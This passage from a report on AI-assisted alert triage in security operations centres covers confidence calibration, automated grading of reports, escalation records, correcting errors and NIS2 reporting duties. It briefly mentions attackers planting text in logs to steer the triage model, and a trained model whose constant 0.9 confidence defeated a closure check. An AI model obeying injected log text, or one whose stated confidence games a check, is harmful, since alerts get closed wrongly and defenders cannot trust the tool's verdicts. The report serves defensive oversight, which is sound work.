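In the first three simulated periods, the policy left 25 attack cases to Gemini 4, which lost none of them. It lost four in the three fresh periods that Canale generated after fixing the design. The later losses are unsurprising, because no losses in 25 cases is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

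Gemini 4 was also less accurate than it appears from the first result. It closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack. No case was lost, because each attack had set off at least one other alert that reached an analyst, often on a linked account or device. Because of this overlap, analysts had to open about four case files for every attack detected.

The confidence requirement also helped. Without it, the model would have missed four more attacks in the first three periods, though there would have been 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. Skipping the model for high-risk alerts changed no decisions in the simulation, since analysts would have received those alerts anyway. But it cut calls to the model by 19%, and it prevents attackers from influencing the model through text they write into the logs for those alerts.

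The policy can't help with attacks that the detection software misses. The software found only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back. A new kind of attack may produce a low risk score or no alert at all, and no rule about closing alerts can correct that.

### What a confidence score is worth

A policy that relies on the model's confidence needs calibrated scores, meaning that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, those with 0.8 are right eight times in ten, and so on. The invented figures below illustrate what a SOC might find when it compares the scores with the results of full investigations.

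| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 126 | 63% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 410 | 82% |

This tool is overconfident. A manager who let it act alone at 0.95 would expect 25 mistakes in 500 verdicts and get 90. The scores are still useful, because verdicts with higher scores are right more often, and the SOC could correct the scores by treating 0.95 as 0.82. The SOC would have to repeat the comparison after a change of model or instructions.

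When attacks are rare, a tool can miss most of them even if its accuracy is high and its confidence scores are calibrated. Suppose it closes 10,000 alerts as benign with a confidence of 0.99, and ten are attacks. The tool was right 99.9% of the time, so its confidence was slightly too low, but those ten could be most of the attacks in the queue. A SOC should therefore also check what scores the tool gives to known attacks.

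Canale measured the confidence of two Gemini models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct verdict and 0.81 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than a constant 0.5. The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Still, these are poor results for a number used to decide whether to close an alert.

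Training can make the confidence score useless. Canale trained a small model on examples that all stated a confidence of 0.9, and the model then gave 0.9 for every alert, so every closure met the policy's confidence requirement. One version of this model lost 15 of the 25 attack cases that depended on it and a version with more training lost none, yet both gave the same confidence score.

He suggests ignoring the number the model writes and instead using the probability it assigns to its verdict, adjusted against known outcomes. He did not test this idea. The adjustment would be essential, because such probabilities were far from GPT-4o's actual accuracy on CVE numbers in the test by Mezzi and colleagues.

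Some designs set a threshold without any such comparison. In the triage system that Zhao and colleagues propose, one model sorts alerts by type of threat and passes each to a specialised model. If the sorting model's confidence is below a limit such as 0.6, the alert goes to a general model or a person instead. They report the system's accuracy, but not how often the sorting was right at different levels of confidence, so a limit of 0.6 might catch most of the sorting errors or almost none.

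### Can software grade the report?

A model can also check whether a finished report justifies its conclusion. MESSALA, a system Okada and colleagues built around their checklist for SOC reports, scores each checklist item from 1 to 5. It makes a quick overall judgement, then breaks the item into specific questions about the report, and combines the two results into a score and written feedback.

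Okada and colleagues compared MESSALA's scores with those of experienced practitioners on 755 checklist items from 50 reports, 40 from working SOCs and ten written by a language model. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, depending on the model MESSALA used. A correlation of 1 means that both sets put the items in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Agreement at the top of that range is useful for picking out weak reports, but too loose for software to approve a report without a person.

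MESSALA's elaborate procedure sometimes improved little on a simple prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best model in the test, MESSALA's correlation was 0.66 and the simple prompt's was 0.65. But the simple prompt's scores were too high, and on average they were further from the practitioners' scores.

MESSALA had a clearer advantage in finding specific faults. The researchers introduced defects into good reports, such as a missing reason for the verdict or a technical finding with no local context. MESSALA's feedback clearly identified 29 of 44 defects, partly identified nine and missed six. The simple prompt clearly identified 16 and missed 13. The researchers judged these results themselves. In a separate comparison, three practitioners from their own company found MESSALA's comments more specific than the simple prompt's but slightly less accurate, and one said MESSALA overemphasised minor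 problems.

In one example, a report attributed unusual network traffic to maintenance work that day, which is the same kind of inference as the false claim about the file server. The simple prompt passed this explanation as sufficient, but MESSALA flagged that the report didn't show which maintenance task had caused which traffic. MESSALA could reasonably flag "to carry out routine maintenance" for the same reason, although every record check had passed it.

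MESSALA checks only the report, not the logs behind it, so it can detect when a reason is missing but not when one is false. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was benign, and the study did not test whether MESSALA could detect an alert that had been wrongly closed. If the AI tool had supported its maintenance claim with an invented ticket number, MESSALA might well have scored the report higher. A lookup in the ticket system would have immediately shown that the number was invented.

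## What should the escalated case record, and who answers for it?

After an analyst escalates an alert, most people who act on it read her text without opening the records behind it. A manager may read only the incident report, and a customer or regulator only a notice based on that report. Each reader has less chance of finding an error than the one before, so the case record has to show whether anyone checked each claim.

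### How an unchecked statement gains authority

Suppose the analyst in the invented finance case had left "This is probably ransomware" in the summary. The ticket's incident type field has no option for "probably", so a colleague selects "ransomware". A manager then writes in the incident report, "The SOC identified ransomware on a finance laptop." The legal team tells customers, "We have suffered a ransomware attack," although nobody has seen an encrypted file.

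The colleague left out the doubt when filling in the field. The apparent source also changed, from a language model to the SOC and then to the company. Someone who later finds the same statement in the ticket, the report and the notice may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

AI tools can write several of these documents. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* generally rated report writing a high-impact, feasible use of language models. At the time of the interview, one engineer's SOC was testing AI-written report text and was unsure whether it would be good enough for customers. The SOC later put it into production. A report that a model drafts from a ticket can't show which statements a person checked unless the ticket records this.

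Zhao and colleagues make a similar error about official guidance in a published paper. They cite Revision 3 of NIST's SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), for a requirement that AI triage systems stay auditable and guard against risks specific to language models, such as instructions hidden in their input. Many of the checks before escalation are based on this guide, but it contains no such requirement. It mentions AI only in a list of business risks to consider when making decisions about incidents. How the error arose is unknown, and people made mistakes like this long before language models. Because the cited document is real and respected, a security manager could easily repeat the claim to an auditor.

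### What the hand-over should contain

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reason for escalating | The analyst's own reason, in a sentence or two |
| Original alert | The unaltered record from the detection tool |
| Claims | Each important claim, marked verified, unverified or refuted |
| Source records | A link to each record, and a saved copy of the decisive ones |
| Searches | Each query, the log it covered, its time window in UTC and its result |
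| Gaps | What nobody could check, and why |
| AI tool | The product, the model and its version, and when it wrote the summary |
| Corrections | What the analyst changed, with the AI's original text kept in the case history |

Most of this follows established advice. NIST recommends recording the actions taken in an investigation and preserving the integrity and origin of those records, whether in a paper logbook or an automatic session log. The checklist by Okada and colleagues covers the methods, the evidence, and any assumptions and constraints, so that a third party can review the work. This report adds the model's version and the corrections to its text, on the reasoning that without them nobody can work out which other cases might contain the same error. Neither NIST nor Okada and colleagues tested whether fuller records lead to better decisions.

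A claim should be marked "verified" only if a named person opened the source record and found that it supports the claim. An automatic citation check isn't enough, because a false claim can pass it. A claim is "refuted" if a record contradicts it. All other claims are "unverified", including those that are probably true.

The model's explanation can't replace the list of searches, because it is the model's account of the evidence. This also applies to the shortened reasoning, three to five bullet points, that Zhao and colleagues' system produces and that they describe as auditable. A reviewer needs the query to find out whether "no related activity" was justified.

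A complete record also needs protection. NIST warns that incident records may contain details of exploited flaws and of staff who may have acted improperly, and recommends restricting access to authorised people. In the finance case, the record names an administrator whose account an intruder may have stolen. If the whole IT department could read it, colleagues might treat her as a suspect.

### A note for the finance case

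The analyst could send tier 2 this note with her corrected summary. The record numbers and the tool's name are invented.

```
REASON       Administrator account logged on to FS-02 from FIN-LT-07
             at 14:19 UTC. Its owner denies logging on.
ALERT        EDR-4471, 14:07 UTC.
VERIFIED     Task Scheduler ran encoded PowerShell, which contacted
             203.0.113.40 (EDR-60412).
             Logon succeeded (logon 88213, address record 5107).
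             Two other finance laptops contacted that address
             (FW-7731, FW-7740).
REFUTED      Word started PowerShell. Three other hosts involved.
UNVERIFIED   Known command-and-control server: listing 14 months old.
             No lateral movement: AI searched wrong hour.
             Ransomware: no supporting record.
SEARCHES     Logons, 14:07-14:47 UTC. Address, previous 90 days.
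ASKED        Desktop team and server manager: no known work.
GAPS         Who created the task. What the script does.
AI           TriageTool 3.2, model build 0914, 14:35 UTC.
CORRECTED    Summary replaced 15:09. Original in history.
```

The reason comes first because tier 2 may start work after reading only that line. The administrator's denial came by phone, so it appears in the note as her statement, not among the verified facts.

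The claim "No lateral movement" is unverified rather than refuted, because the unexplained logon doesn't prove that the attack has spread. If the analyst marked it as refuted, she would be putting her own name to another unproven claim.

### Correcting what people have already read

Suppose the ticket system had automatically emailed the AI's first summary to the IT director at 14:35. The analyst replaced the text at 15:09, but the director's copy still says that there is no lateral movement. To prevent this, the case record should list who received each version, when and by what route. A correction should go to all of them and state the old claim, what is wrong with it and what to do differently:

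> We are correcting the 14:35 summary. The statement that there was no lateral movement was based on a search of the wrong hour. We have since found an unexplained administrator logon to the file server. Please treat the server as possibly compromised.

People who have already acted on the old version need a phone call as well, since they may not read a second email in time. The old version should stay in the case history, marked as superseded, because someone may later need to know why the director left the server running.

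NIST recommends procedures that set out what to report, to whom and when, including regular updates. It also says staff should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to finish. It doesn't describe how to withdraw a false statement, so the steps above are based on reasoning.

The company may also have to send corrections to other organisations. NIST describes the benefits of sharing signs of an attack with others, for example through an industry group. If the company had shared the address as a "known command-and-control server", other members might have added it to their own lists. The AI tool could then find those lists in a later case and cite them as independent confirmation of its own claim. A withdrawal therefore has to reach every group that received the original.

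### What to do with refuted claims

Each refuted or unsupported claim should lead to a fix for its cause. In the finance case, the software that builds login queries should convert UTC to the log's time zone. The tool should count machines by device identifier instead of by name, and name a parent process only if the process record includes one. The SOC can save each error with its source records as a test and rerun the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

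Reviewing old cases is more urgent. If the tool searched the wrong hour of the login records for this alert, it probably did so for every similar alert since the clocks went forward in March. Some of those alerts are now closed because the tool reported no suspicious logons, and they could include a series of missed attacks. The SOC should rerun those searches, starting with alerts that involved important servers or administrator accounts.

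A security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggested that a language model could match new alerts with earlier ones and recommend the same response. If the earlier cases contain unchecked statements, the model will reuse them as precedents, so a SOC that builds such a system should let it use only verified claims.

### Reporting deadlines under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents. It applies to organisations classed as "essential" or "important", in sectors such as energy, transport and health, through each member state's national law. According to a chart by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or damage to other people. The stages below come from copies and summaries of Article 23 by Springlex (2022) and the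 law firms Taylor Wessing and Hannes Snellman.

| Deadline | Report | Contents include |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Early warning | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Incident notification | Updates to the early warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available indicators of the attack |
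| On request | Intermediate report | Changes in status |
| One month after the notification | Final report | Measures taken and under way, and any effect on other countries |

If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead and has a month after it finishes handling the incident to send the final report. Trust service providers, which provide electronic signatures and similar services, have only 24 hours to send the full notification if the incident affects those services, so they have much less time to check what an AI tool has written.

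A company can base the early warning on suspicion, without proof. If NIS2 applied to the finance case, the company could report a suspected malicious logon within 24 hours without naming a type of attack. It could then correct or add to this in the notification two days later.

The final report can be due about 33 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. If its EDR keeps records for only 30 days, the evidence from the first day will have been deleted by then, and links to it in the hand-over note will no longer work. The saved copies of decisive records will still be available.

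### When a report contains an AI error

Article 32 of the directive (official text on EUR-Lex) makes it a serious infringement to give the authorities "false or grossly inaccurate information" about an incident. Article 32 covers essential organisations, and Article 33 applies the same rule to important ones. The authorities must take intent or negligence into account, and they can demand documents and data, which could include the case record. Member states must also ensure that people who represent or control an organisation can be held liable for breaching their duty to ensure that it complies.

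Neither article mentions AI, so neither makes an exception for a false statement that an AI tool wrote. An honest early assessment that later changes is probably safe, since the directive provides for updates. A company that reported "no other systems affected" when nobody had opened the search behind that claim would find it harder to argue that it had taken care. These conclusions are based on the text of the law, not on a court ruling.

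Practitioners disagree about the law. Among the Europeans interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, one analyst believed there were no rules on such use of AI, while an engineer considered the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation.

The recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, which explain the directive but aren't binding, urge member states to ensure that reporting doesn't take staff away from handling the incident. This gives companies a reason to let AI draft the report, and to keep verified claims in the case record so that checking the draft takes minutes.

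In May 2026, a group made up of member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common forms for companies to report incidents, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). MLex's *EU cyber agencies back common cybersecurity incident reporting templates* (2026) reported that the forms were expected to become mandatory later. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that organisations must still deal with several notifications and national portals.

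A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single channel for reports under several EU laws but keep the NIS2 deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". An AI error in such a report could reach several authorities at once, although a correction might reach them just as quickly.

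NIST's guide, by contrast, is voluntary for organisations outside the US government. It distinguishes "recommendations", which an organisation should follow, from "considerations", which it should think about. It has no rules specific to AI enrichment, but its advice on recording investigations applies to enrichment as it does to everything else in a case.

### When a provider's AI supplies the context

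Many organisations pay a managed security provider to run some or all of their SOC. If the provider's AI wrongly reports "no lateral movement" and the provider's analyst forwards it, the customer may leave an infected server running overnight. A security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief of security or the vendor would be responsible for such a mistake. The chief added that a customer whose files had been encrypted would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology.

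NIST describes this as shared responsibility and recommends that a contract clearly set out who does what. The division should cover how information flows between the two sides, whether the provider may act on the customer's behalf, and any limits on this, such as whether it may shut down a service to contain an attack. NIST doesn't discuss AI here, but a contract could apply the same advice to AI enrichment by settling these points:

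- which claims a person at the provider must verify before the customer receives them;
- whether the customer can see the source records and searches;
- how soon the provider must report an error it discovers;
- whether the provider must announce a change of model;
- who decides to isolate a machine, and on what evidence.

The time limit for corrections should account for the customer's legal deadlines. If the provider discovers its error on the second day but tells the customer on the fifth, the customer may already have repeated the false statement in its 72-hour notification. A customer that hires a provider keeps its duty to report under NIS2, and a provider that the directive also covers has duties of its own.

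As a starting point, each side should answer for what it was able to check. The provider ran the searches, so it should answer for whether the records support its claims. The customer knows its own business and decides what to shut down, and should be responsible for that decision. If the provider had marked "no lateral movement" as unverified and advised isolating the server, the customer would bear much more of the responsibility for leaving it on. But the customer would have had little way of knowing the claim was unverified if the provider had presented it as fact and kept the query to itself. The contract and national law may divide liability differently.

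The provider remains responsible even if it labels claims "unverified", and it should check at least those that would change the customer's decision. Many customers hire a provider because they have no analysts of their own, so they can't check the claims themselves.

Correcting errors across customers raises a confidentiality problem. Some engineers interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* worried about data leaking from one customer's environment to another's, and one security chief's company gives every customer a separate server. A provider that finds a time-zone error in one customer's case should check all other customers' cases for it, but it can share the type of error without sharing the case. NIST suggests that contracts specify whether the provider may share incident information with identifying details removed.

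The analyst's name in the record shows who checked each claim, but she shouldn't be the only person blamed for an error, especially if she had three minutes per alert and no access to the AI's queries. In its incident response guide, NIST recommends giving everyone involved the authority their role requires. The guide is based on a framework that holds an organisation's leadership accountable for cybersecurity risk. The managers who choose the tool, set the workload and decide which checks to skip should answer for the errors those decisions cause.
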